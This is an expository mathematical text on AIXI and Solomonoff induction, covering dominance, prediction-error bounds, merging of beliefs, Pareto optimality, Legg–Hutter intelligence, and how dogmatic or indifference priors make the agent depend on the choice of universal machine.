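Deterministic programs can represent chance because a program can begin with a description of the lever machine and use its remaining bits as random numbers. To pay a coin with probability 0.6, the program reads its bits as a binary fraction until it is clear whether the fraction is below 0.6, which takes two bits on average. If the description is d bits long, a random program begins with it with probability 2^−d, and a share ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) of the possible continuations produces the percepts e_1:t. Together these programs contribute 2^−d · ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t), one term of a weighted sum over environments with chance. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in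 *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, conclude that acting on beliefs about deterministic programs is the same as acting on beliefs about a much larger class of environments with chance.

For sequences without actions, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the two constructions produce the same set of mixtures, apart from the value for the empty sequence. Each universal machine gives the same mixture as some lower semicomputable choice of weights, and vice versa. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) adds that one fixed list of semimeasures with computable weights is enough.

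If one fixes the machine and uses the weights 2^−K(ν), the two versions of ξ agree only up to a constant factor. Hutter asserts that this also holds for environments with actions, but omits the proof that random bits and a suitable machine can generate every environment in M.

Two mixtures that agree up to a constant factor can make quite different predictions. Suppose the first assigns probability 0.12 to a history followed by a coin and 0.08 to the same history followed by nothing, while the second assigns 0.06 and 0.16. The corresponding probabilities differ by a factor of two, but after that history the first mixture predicts a coin with probability 0.6 and the second with probability about 0.27.

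### Why results about sequences don't simply carry over

If computability doesn't matter, a whole history a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … can be treated as one sequence, which is convenient because much is known about sequences without actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turn any chronological semimeasure into an ordinary semimeasure over histories by choosing each action uniformly at random. Dividing the probability of a history that ends in a percept by the probability of the same history without that percept then recovers the environment's one-step probabilities.

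The first of these steps preserves lower semicomputability, since a rising series of approximations still rises when multiplied by a fixed number, but the division may not. Suppose the approximations are 0.1 for the numerator and 0.2 for the denominator, so the ratio is 0.5. If only the denominator then rises, to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.25. A lower semicomputable semimeasure over histories may therefore give an environment outside M. Wyeth and Hutter write that the correspondence "does not seem to hold" for lower semicomputable semimeasures, and that a clean counterexample seems hard to find. Until somebody settles the question, one cannot define M simply as the environments that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures over histories.

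### Dominance

The most useful property of the mixture is dominance. For every environment ν in M, every sequence of actions and every sequence of percepts,

ξ(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) ≥ w_ν ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t).

The inequality holds because ξ is a sum of nonnegative terms, and the right-hand side is one of them. In the construction with random programs, counting only the programs that begin with a description of ν is enough to prove it.

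The factor w_ν is the same for histories of any length. If ν has a program of 100 bits, ξ gives every sequence of percepts at least 2^−100 times the probability that ν gives it. Giving every sequence some positive probability is much easier. A predictor that treats each percept as a fair coin toss does so, but it does not dominate the environment that always returns 0. That environment gives a sequence of t zeros probability 1, while the predictor gives it 2^−t, which falls below any fixed positive factor as t grows. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, uses this example to separate machines that can print every sequence from machines that are universal in a stronger sense.

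Any countable class has a mixture that dominates it, but that mixture may be far from computable. Hutter compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures on sequences without actions. Of these, the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures is the largest that some function with convergent approximations can dominate. No such function dominates all the probability measures that have convergent approximations, by essentially the same argument as for computable measures. Some larger classes outside the comparison do contain a dominating element, and Hutter mentions one found by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

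The mixture is missing some probability at every point, though dominance doesn't require this. For sequences without actions, Wood and colleagues prove that after any t symbols the mixture loses at least a share c · 2^−K(t) of its remaining probability, where c is a fixed positive number. This is because for any program that continues the sequence, another program runs the first until it has printed t symbols and then stops. The second program is longer only by a description of t and a fixed number of bits. So however long the data have continued, the mixture still assigns some probability to their stopping at that point.

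If the true environment μ belongs to M, dominance holds for μ as well. Leike and Hutter consider this assumption rather weak because M is so large. But there are uncountably many environments and only countably many programs, so M leaves out most environments, such as a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. Leaving out this coin is fairly harmless, because the environment of the coin and the urn belongs to M and its predictions approach whatever bias the coin has. A more serious problem is that M leaves out environments that contain AIXI itself, because AIXI is too hard to compute.

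### Hidden mechanisms and the length of programs

The coin and the urn define the same environment, and a program for it might simulate an urn, simulate a coin, or just apply the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2). The environment's weight in the sum depends only on the length of the shortest such program.

In the construction with random bits, all three programs contribute. Suppose the parts that describe the environment are 180 bits long for the formula, 200 for the urn and 230 for the coin. The urn program adds about a millionth to the formula's contribution, and the coin program adds far less. Observations never change these proportions, because each percept has the same probability under all three programs. Sunehag and Hutter note that counting all programs gives the same weights as counting only the shortest, up to a constant factor.

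The length of a program depends little on how many hidden states the environment has. The 20-bit register from the work on predictive states has about a million hidden states, but its program needs only the rules for flipping and rotating the bits and the number 20. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a program that takes a billion years to produce each percept has the same weight as a fast one of the same length.

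All these lengths depend on the universal machine. If a c-bit program lets one machine imitate another, the first machine's programs need be at most c bits longer than the second's, so its weights are at most 2^c times smaller. This factor is the same for every environment, which is enough for dominance, but it can be enormous. One can even design a machine on which the single bit 0 is a complete program for the urn, giving that environment half of the total weight. Young notes that a poor choice of machine can make the bounds on prediction errors arbitrarily large, and some choices lead to priors that ruin AIXI's behaviour.

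A program's weight also need not depend only on its length. Suppose the random bits come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9. A program of ten ones then has probability 0.35, while an equally long program of ten zeros has probability 10^−10. Sterkenburg reports that, for sequences without actions, biased bits used with suitable universal machines produce the same set of mixtures as fair bits. The mixture's predictions are guaranteed to converge because of dominance, so he finds it unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

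## What can be proved about predicting percepts?

If the true environment μ has positive weight in the mixture ξ, then ξ eventually predicts percepts as well as μ does. The expected total prediction error over all time is finite, with an upper bound that depends only on the weight w_μ. The proof relies mainly on dominance, which means that ξ is at least w_μ times μ.

### The bound on prediction errors

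Fix any policy π and let μ produce the percepts. The history h_n then has probability μ^π(h_n), while the mixture gives it probability ξ^π(h_n). Both are products that contain the same policy factors, so these factors cancel in the ratio:

μ^π(h_n) / ξ^π(h_n) = μ(e_1:n ‖ a_1:n) / ξ(e_1:n ‖ a_1:n) ≤ 1/w_μ

The inequality on the right is dominance. The bound holds for every policy because the ratio on the left doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions. If the agent picks levers by tossing a fair coin, for example, both probabilities in the ratio contain the factor (1/2)^n, which cancels.

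The relative entropy D_n measures how far the mixture is from the truth over n cycles. It is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio, over the histories that π and μ produce together. Since the ratio never exceeds 1/w_μ,

D_n = E[ln(μ^π(h_n) / ξ^π(h_n))] ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

The right side does not contain n, so the bound is the same for ten cycles and for ten billion.

The ratio for the whole history is a product of ratios for single percepts, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. So D_n is the sum, over all cycles k up to n, of the average of

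d_k = Σ_e μ(e | h_(k−1) a_k) · ln[μ(e | h_(k−1) a_k) / ξ(e | h_(k−1) a_k)].

The quantity d_k is the relative entropy between the two predictions of a single percept. It is at least the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. Suppose that a lever pays a coin with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, and that ξ gives the coin probability 0.5. The squared differences are 0.01 for the coin and 0.01 for nothing, so their sum is 0.02, while d_k is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.0201. The inequality also holds when ξ's probabilities add up to less than 1, because the missing probability can be assigned to an extra outcome, "no further percept", which has probability 0 under μ.

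Putting these steps together gives the central bound:

Σ_k E[Σ_e (μ(e | h_(k−1) a_k) − ξ(e | h_(k−1) a_k))²] ≤ ln(1/w_μ),

where k runs over all cycles, without end. If a sum of nonnegative terms has a finite average, then with probability 1 the sum is finite and its terms tend to zero. So the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that the agent actually experiences.

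Solomonoff proved the original version in 1978 for sequences of zeros and ones. Hutter extended it to any finite set of symbols in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. His proof groups the symbols by whether ξ overestimates or underestimates their probability, which reduces the inequality to the case of two symbols. Writing each symbol as a block of bits would not have been enough, because the predictor has to predict the whole block before it sees any of the bits.

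### How many mistakes the bound allows

For an environment with weight 2^−100, the bound is ln(2^100) = 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. If there are two possible percepts, a cycle in which ξ is wrong by 0.1 about the probability of a coin adds 0.02 to the total squared error. The average number of cycles with an error of 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,466, out of infinitely many. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 347,000. An unlucky run can exceed the average, but the chance that its total squared error reaches a hundred times the bound is at most 1 in 100.

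In an environment without chance, one can count wrong guesses directly. Suppose the predictor guesses, in each cycle, the percept to which ξ gives the highest probability. If the guess is wrong, ξ gave the correct percept a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability ξ gives to the whole sequence at least halves. By dominance, this probability is never below 2^−100. As Leike points out, this limits the number of wrong guesses, which in this case is at most 100.

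When the environment involves chance, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. Hutter proves that if it makes E mistakes on average, a predictor that uses ξ makes at most 2H + 2√(E·H) more on average, where H = ln(1/w_μ). With H = 69.3 and E = 10,000, the bound is about 1,800 extra mistakes, or 18 per cent of E. With the same H and E = 1,000,000, it is about 16,800, or less than 2 per cent.

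The square root matters only when the percepts are close to a fair coin toss. When there are only two possible percepts, Leike proves that if their true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε, the average excess is at most H/ε. An agent that always pulls the left lever of the lever machine meets only the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, so ε is 0.1. If that environment had weight 2^−100, the average excess would be at most about 693 mistakes, however long the agent played.

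All these numbers depend on the universal machine that sets the weights. Each bit that a different machine adds to the shortest program for μ raises the bound on the squared error by about 0.69. But Leike notes that the predictions still converge even with a terrible choice of machine.

The bound also gives no cycle by which the errors must end. Leike describes the convergence as fast, because the total error is small, but also slow, because ξ always assigns some probability, at least a fixed multiple of 2^−K(t), to the data stopping after t percepts. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions, so this probability is comparatively large at some very late cycles. No computable function that tends to zero bounds the error from above at every cycle.

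### Beliefs about the whole future

A predictor can guess well without having the right probabilities. If the percept 1 has probability 1/3, a predictor that always gives it probability 1/4 will guess 0 every time and make the same mistakes as one that gives it the correct 1/3. But an agent that compares expected rewards needs correct probabilities, often for events far in the future.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about events that may concern the entire infinite future, such as "the left lever pays infinitely often". It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Meulemans and colleagues state the theorem for agents: for any policy π, if ξ^π dominates μ^π, then with probability 1 under μ^π the two distributions merge, meaning that the total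 variation distance between their predictions of the whole future tends to zero.

The earlier urn example shows what merging adds. Suppose the agent watches a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and predicts it with the urn's formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2). The predictions for the next toss converge to 0.6. But the urn's distribution spreads the long-run proportion of heads over a continuous range, so the probability that it is exactly 0.6 remains zero after any number of tosses. That probability is 1 for the real coin, so the total variation distance stays at 1. The squared errors shrink, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, roughly as 0.48 ln n.

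AIXI's mixture does merge with this coin, because the coin with probability 0.6 has its own positive weight. M does not include coins with an uncomputable bias. Leike notes that the mixture predicts single tosses of such a coin well but does not merge with it.

Merging lets an agent become confident of a general law from a finite number of cases. In Leike's example, each percept shows whether an object is a raven and whether it is black, and the true environment never produces a raven that isn't black. The probability under ξ that no non-black raven will ever appear then tends to 1.

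The theorem requires less than dominance. Blackwell and Dubins assumed only that every event with positive probability under the true distribution also has positive probability under the predictor's. Leike reports a converse by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which shows that this condition is also necessary for predictors that give every finite sequence positive probability.

### The agent learns the value of its own policy

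The value of a policy is the average of a number between 0 and 1, the discounted sum of future rewards. If two distributions over the future differ by at most 0.01 in total variation, the averages of any such number differ by at most 0.01. Merging therefore implies

V_ξ^π(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1 under μ^π.

This is on-policy value convergence. An agent that follows π eventually estimates correctly how much reward π will bring, whatever π is.

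The discount determines how much of the merging theorem this needs. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 cycles always hold about 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so the agent never needs to look much further ahead. Leike shows that for such discounts it is enough that predictions for any fixed number of cycles ahead converge. With weights of 1/k², the number of cycles that matter keeps growing. At cycle 1,000, it takes about the next 99,000 cycles to cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight. Merging is still enough in this case, but accurate predictions of only the next few percepts are not.

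### Actions the agent does not take

Suppose a new machine has a right lever that pays half the time and a left lever that either always pays or never pays. The agent's mixture contains only two environments, one for each possible behavior of the left lever. The environment in which the left lever always pays has weight 0.05, and γ is 0.9.

Pulling the right lever forever has value 0.5. If the agent tries the left lever once, it finds out which environment it is in. With probability 0.05, the left lever pays, and the agent can collect a coin in every cycle, for a value of 1. With probability 0.95, the agent loses one cycle and returns to the right lever, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The average value of trying the left lever is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, which is less than 0.5, so the best policy under the mixture is to pull the right lever.

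The right lever behaves identically in both environments, so its payouts never change the environments' weights. The agent therefore faces the same calculation every cycle and never pulls the left lever. Suppose the left lever in fact always pays. The agent's estimate of its own policy, 0.5, is correct from the start, and its predictions for the right lever contain no error. But it assigns probability 0.05 to a coin from the left lever, when the true probability is 1.

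The central bound allows this because it averages over the actions that π takes, so errors about a lever the agent never pulls do not count. The squared error for the left lever is 2 × 0.95², or about 1.8, in every cycle. The bound for an environment of weight 0.05 is ln 20, or about 3.0, so two such errors on levers the agent pulled would exceed it. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee high long-run reward.

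Choosing the left lever at random once in a hundred cycles would solve the problem here, because the left lever would then be part of the policy. Leike remarks that with enough exploration all actions become on-policy. Agents that seek information instead of reward can also learn the value of policies they do not follow. But an agent that maximises expected reward under ξ explores only when it expects the information to bring at least as much reward as it loses by exploring.

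### What the proof uses

The central bound requires μ to have positive weight and the agent to update the mixture on everything it perceives. After a history h_t, the weight of an environment ν becomes

w(ν | h_t) = w_ν · ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) / ξ(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t).

Percepts are the only data in this formula, and the bound limits the error in predicting them. The proof doesn't refer to a state, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will identify the mechanism that produces the percepts.

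The proof also does not require situations to repeat. For example, suppose a lever gives a reward in every prime-numbered cycle and no others. A method that counts results separately for each history would learn nothing, since no history repeats. But every environment in the mixture makes predictions for every history, so a percept in cycle 7 changes the weights that determine the prediction for cycle 1,009. A short program computes the primes, so ξ makes few mistakes.

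The environment may also change over time, since Meulemans and colleagues stress that the theorem does not assume stationarity (fixed statistical laws) or ergodicity. The environment can include other agents that are themselves learning, but the whole environment, including those agents, must still have positive weight. This condition, which they call a grain of truth, is hard to meet when the other agents reason in the same way.

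Hutter proves the bound for any countable class of distributions with any positive weights, so the proof does not need Kolmogorov complexity either. The weights 2^−K(ν) make the bound smaller for environments with short programs.

### Does the bound justify induction?

The problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume, is to explain why past observations give any reason to expect one future over another. According to a standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, Solomonoff's theory "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution", but Sterkenburg argues that it does not. A universal prior would be an exception to the common view among Bayesian philosophers that a prior expresses assumptions about the world, which suit some circumstances and not others, and that nothing justifies these assumptions absolutely.

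The convergence theorem alone cannot establish the exception, because it assumes that μ belongs to the class. For the class of computable environments, this amounts to assuming that nature is computable, a claim Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

A defender can instead argue, much as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach did, that even if no method is certain to succeed, one might succeed whenever any method does. Success here can be measured by log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the percept that occurred, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality shows that, on every possible sequence, ξ's total loss is at most log₂(1/w_ν) bits more than ν's. This needs no assumption about where the data come from. If the possible methods are those a computer can carry out, a mixture of all computable predictors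 does nearly as well as any of them.

But by Putnam's argument this mixture is not computable, so it is not one of the possible methods. Using the larger class M does not solve this, because its mixture's predictions are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg shows that allowing still less computable methods does not help, because the same difficulties recur at each higher level. Anyone who approximates the mixture must also decide when to stop computing and make a prediction. If they use a computable rule to decide, the resulting method is a computable predictor and is no longer universal.

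Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory is useful as an ideal to approximate. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine on which that method counts as an early approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. If there is no reason to prefer one machine, approximating the ideal just means including as many hypotheses as possible, and every method used in practice would still depend on restrictive assumptions.

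Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, answer this criticism by conceding that no predictor is best in an absolute sense and that simplicity depends on the language of description. They add that past success cannot justify a prior, since expecting past success to continue is itself an induction. They replace simplicity with accessibility, meaning that a predictor should do well against any rival that somebody could actually write, given the information available.

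Their version of Solomonoff's predictor runs on a universal machine with an extra tape q, which contains all the information the observer already has, such as a copy of the World Wide Web. If the observer has a programming language better suited to the problem, it is also on the tape, where a short program can find it. They prove that on any data x, a rival program p can beat this predictor by at most the amount of information about x that is in p but not in q, plus a constant that depends on the machine. A program containing next year's sports results can beat the predictor by a wide margin, but nobody can write that program now. A program containing a billion random bits unrelated to the data gains nothing from them, though a bound based on program length would allow it a billion-bit advantage.

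The theorem answers the question "which language?" better than an appeal to simplicity does, because an observer's information is not a matter of taste. But Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor may be inaccurate and that the theorem shows only that no realistic alternative is much better. So the theorem doesn't solve Hume's problem, which requires a reason to trust predictions.

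The new predictor is also uncomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for any computable predictor, there is another that takes about as long to run and confidently makes the opposite predictions, and the first can do unboundedly worse than the second. They suggest that a system with far more computing power than its rivals could still aim for a similar guarantee. The dominance argument supports this to some extent, because a mixture of all programs up to a given length and running time is computable and does nearly as well as any of them. But the limits on length and time are restrictive assumptions of the kind that Sterkenburg says every usable method must make.

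## Is the agent that is best on average best in any stronger sense?

The agent that never pulls the left lever has the best policy under its prior, but if the left lever always pays, the agent collects only half the available reward. AIXI likewise maximises an average over all environments in M, weighted by the prior, and this guarantees little about its reward in the one environment it is in. In 2002 Hutter proved that a policy that maximises such an average is also Pareto optimal and balanced Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class, and that the choice of universal machine determines which policies are balanced Pareto optimal.

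### A weighted sum of values

A policy's value is an average over histories, and under the mixture the probability of each history is a weighted sum of its probabilities in the separate environments. The value before the first cycle is therefore a weighted sum too:

V_ξ^π = Σ w_ν V_ν^π

In other words, for a fixed policy, value is linear in the environment. After a history h, the same equation holds with the updated weights w(ν | h).

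The values below are for the machine with the doubtful left lever and γ = 0.9. "Try left once" pulls the left lever first, stays with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches permanently to the right lever.

| Policy | Left lever always pays (weight 0.05) | Left lever never pays (weight 0.95) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try left once | 1 | 0.45 | 0.4775 |
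| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent that knew its environment from the start could get 1 in one case and 0.5 in the other, for a weighted average of 0.525. The best policy for the mixture gets 0.5, which is 0.025 less because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Hutter proves that the best value under a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the best values in its environments.

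### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. In the table, "always left" is not Pareto optimal, because "try left once" does equally well if the left lever gives reward and better if it doesn't.

The policy that maximises V_ξ is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. V_ξ is the weighted sum of a policy's values across the environments, and every weight is positive, so such a policy would have a higher V_ξ than the maximum, which is impossible. The proof works for any countable class of environments and any positive weights.

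Pareto optimality still allows for a rival that loses a little in a few environments and gains a lot in many. Hutter therefore also proved balanced Pareto optimality. If π_ξ maximises V_ξ, then for every other policy π′,

Σ w_ν (V_ν^(π_ξ) − V_ν^(π′)) ≥ 0.

So a rival's weighted gains never exceed its weighted losses. For example, compared with the policy "always right", trying the left lever once gains 0.5 in an environment of weight 0.05 but loses 0.05 in an environment of weight 0.95. The weighted gain is 0.025 and the weighted loss is 0.0475.

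Under AIXI's weights, this limits a rival's gains much more tightly in simple environments than in complex ones. Suppose a rival does worse than AIXI only in one environment with a 100-bit program, where it loses 0.1. It can then gain at most about 0.0001 in an environment with a 90-bit program. With a 110-bit program, the limit is about 102, which has no effect because values never exceed 1. A specialist can therefore easily beat AIXI in a complex environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

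### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the weighted average into a definition of intelligence. They start from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalise it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) V_ν^π.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure sums over the computable environments in which total reward can never exceed 1, so it needs no discount. Leike and Hutter instead use the class M, a discount and any universal prior. Linearity then gives Υ_ξ(π) = V_ξ^π. AIXI is the policy that maximises V_ξ^π, so it has the highest possible intelligence by definition. The sum in balanced Pareto optimality is the difference between two such scores, so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when its intelligence is maximal.

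The measure ranks some familiar systems plausibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and acts at random a tenth of the time, scores higher. Learners that remember more or plan further ahead generally score higher still.

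A high score doesn't guarantee success in any particular environment, and Legg and Hutter did not intend it to. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Each "yes" earns a note until the thirteenth, when a player who says "yes" is shot. An intelligent player has learned by then to say "yes" and is shot, while a dim one may survive by luck. Legg and Hutter want to reward the reasoning that works best on average, even if it sometimes fails.

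Every policy's score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because M contains an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. Leike and Hutter also show that a computable policy can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first actions in a table. With γ = 0.9 and two possible percepts, a table for 44 cycles brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's. The table needs about 18 trillion entries, one for each sequence of percepts the agent might have seen, and no algorithm can fill it in.

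### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

"Always left" was not Pareto optimal among the two environments in the table, but "try left once" no longer dominates it in a larger class that includes the following machine. The machine pays nothing in cycle 1. If the agent pulls the left lever in cycle 2, the machine pays a coin in that cycle and every later one, whatever the agent does afterwards. Otherwise it never pays. "Always left" has value 0.9 here because it misses only the first coin. "Try left once" gets nothing from its first pull, switches to the right lever in cycle 2 and has value 0.

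The same construction works for any policy π and any rival. If the rival does better than π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both can produce. Leike and Hutter build an environment that first returns the percepts of this history. If the next action is the one π takes, the reward is 1 forever, and otherwise it is 0 forever. π beats the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment.

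The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action, so it belongs to M. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment". Every policy has a buddy environment against each rival, so all policies are Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. Buddy environments are POMDPs with finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes.

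This doesn't contradict the 2002 theorem, but that theorem is true of every policy, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Balanced Pareto optimality does single out a policy, because it weighs the buddy environments against each other, but which policy it singles out depends on the weights.

### The dogmatic prior

The weights can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For a computable policy π, such as "always go right", called the dogma, Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that gives percepts with the same probabilities as the mixture ξ while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives reward 0 forever. This environment belongs to M because ξ is lower semicomputable and π is computable.

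For a small number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every environment in M has a positive weight in ξ and therefore in ξ′, so ξ′ is a universal mixture. The weights don't have to add up to 1.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign every percept the same probability, so their relative weights don't change, and the agent could refute ν only by departing from π. Until then, ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a share of ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.99 and 0.01 when ε = 0.01.

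After a history h, following π is worth V_ξ^π(h), because ν and ξ assign it the same value. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) on average. As long as V_ξ^π(h) is greater than ε, following π is the only optimal choice. If the dogma is "always right" and the right lever gives a reward half the time, the agent learns to expect about 0.5 from pulling right and at most 0.0099 from pulling left. It departs from the dogma only if the value it expects from following it falls close to zero.

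Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π there is a universal mixture under which AIXI's value is as close as one likes to that of π in every environment. They choose ε smaller than the value of π after every history of up to, say, 44 cycles. Such an ε exists because there are only finitely many of these histories and the value of π is positive after each. AIXI then follows π for 44 cycles, and with γ = 0.9 the later cycles change the value by less than 0.01.

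Such an agent can fail at easy tasks. Suppose it receives reward 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and following its dogma makes it predict only every third bit correctly. It then earns 1/3 per cycle on average, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing at random. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that cares only about its next reward escapes the dogma. When it is sure that the dogma's next prediction is wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying, so it disobeys and finds that the threat was false.

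The dogmatic prior also makes intelligence scores depend on the machine. For any mixture ξ, some computable policy scores close to the minimum, because it can copy the first actions of an agent that minimises reward. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy also scores close to the minimum under ξ. A different mixture can give almost all its weight to an environment that returns reward 0 forever if the first action is the one the original AIXI takes, and reward 1 forever otherwise. The original AIXI then scores almost 0, and the best other agents score almost 1. Leike and Hutter note that there is a universal mixture under which doing nothing is almost maximally intelligent.

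### The indifference prior

Another bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between all policies when its lifetime is finite, meaning that its discount weights are zero after cycle m. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be the original universal machine. Leike and Hutter construct a new machine that reads the first m bits of its program and swaps the two actions in cycle k if the k-th bit is 1. It then passes the resulting actions to U, which runs the rest of the program.

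The mixture assigns probabilities as if fair coin tosses had produced the program. U therefore receives uniformly random actions for the first m cycles, whatever the agent does. Each bit applies to only one cycle, so the agent can't learn from past swaps. All policies have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

For the lever machine from the first section, random swaps would replace all four rows of the table with their average, which is 0.2425 for the percepts 1, 1, then 0.3075, 0.2675 and 0.1825 for the others. Every policy would then have value 0.53, the same value as choosing each lever by coin toss.

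This prior is more obviously contrived than the dogmatic one. The new machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction works only for the chosen lifetime. If the agent lives longer, its later actions matter again.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Changing the universal Turing machine raises the bound on total squared prediction error by at most a constant. Switching to the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 can determine everything the agent does, but every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its previous weight, so the bound rises by at most ln 200, or about 5.3, over all time.

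A single bit of program length can change what the agent does. If the program for the environment in which the left lever always pays were one bit shorter, that environment's weight would be 0.1 instead of 0.05. Trying the left lever once would then have an expected value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, compared with 0.5 for "always right". The agent would try the left lever and find that it pays, and its true value would rise from 0.5 to 1, but the bound on prediction errors would change by only 0.69.

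Action is so sensitive because the agent takes the action with the highest value, and a tiny change in the weights can change which action that is. Its actions also determine which percepts it receives, so an agent with bad weights may avoid the actions that would correct them. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it keeps receiving percepts that correct its weights. Leike and Hutter hold that, for the same reason, there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, meaning a theorem that bounds the effect of a change of machine by a constant.

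Pareto optimality does not explain the difference. The advantage of ξ as a predictor is its error bound, and Pareto optimality is a weak condition for predictors too. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that no other predictor has squared errors at least as small as ξ's in every environment. But when the class contains all computable environments, the same is true of any computable predictor that gives every sequence positive probability. Such a predictor makes no errors in the environment whose probabilities match its own predictions, and any other predictor makes some.

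This advantage holds only in the long run. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) points out that on some odd machines, a sequence of zeros that switches to ones has a shorter program than a sequence of all zeros. After ten zeros, a predictor based on such a machine may predict a one. Predictors based on different machines eventually converge because each dominates the other, but Neth adds that their computable approximations don't always converge.

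### Restricting the choice of machine

One reply is that dogmatic priors come from unnatural machines and that a sensible choice of machine would avoid them. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, such as its number of states and symbols, and expected the remaining differences to be minor for highly intelligent agents. They also admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

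In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried the idea in practice by sampling environment programs from a simple universal machine and testing agents on them. The first machine they tried gave sensible results, which stayed qualitatively the same after minor modifications. They acknowledge that this is only one data point. It is some evidence that a machine chosen without ill intent will give sensible results, but does not show what makes a machine natural.

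In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a principled way to decide which universal machines are natural. In his scheme, universal machines imitate one another at random, with a higher probability when the translation program is shorter. The natural machines would be those that come up most often in the long run. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable long-run distribution exists.

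One could instead require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine, in both directions. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since imitating the original machine on the new one takes m extra bits. The requirement is less effective against dogmatic priors. Imitating the original machine on the dogmatic one takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, or seven for ε = 0.01. Imitating the dogmatic machine on the original one mainly requires a description of the dogma, which can be as short as "always go right". Leike and Hutter also object that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

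*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proposes a different restriction, for a setting where rewards can be negative. An environment must have the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that treats rewards as punishments and vice versa then gets the negative of the original agent's score, and an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. This is a sensible way to set the middle of the scale, but it doesn't exclude dogmatism. For example, an environment can copy a symmetric ξ as long as the agent pulls the right lever, and give reward 0 forever after any other pull. This environment is its own mirror image, so the restriction doesn't limit its weight.

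### Accepting a relative standard

The other reply is to accept that intelligence is relative to a machine. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* suggests this could be an advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. Leike and Hutter also conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", but allow that it may still be a gold standard for AI.

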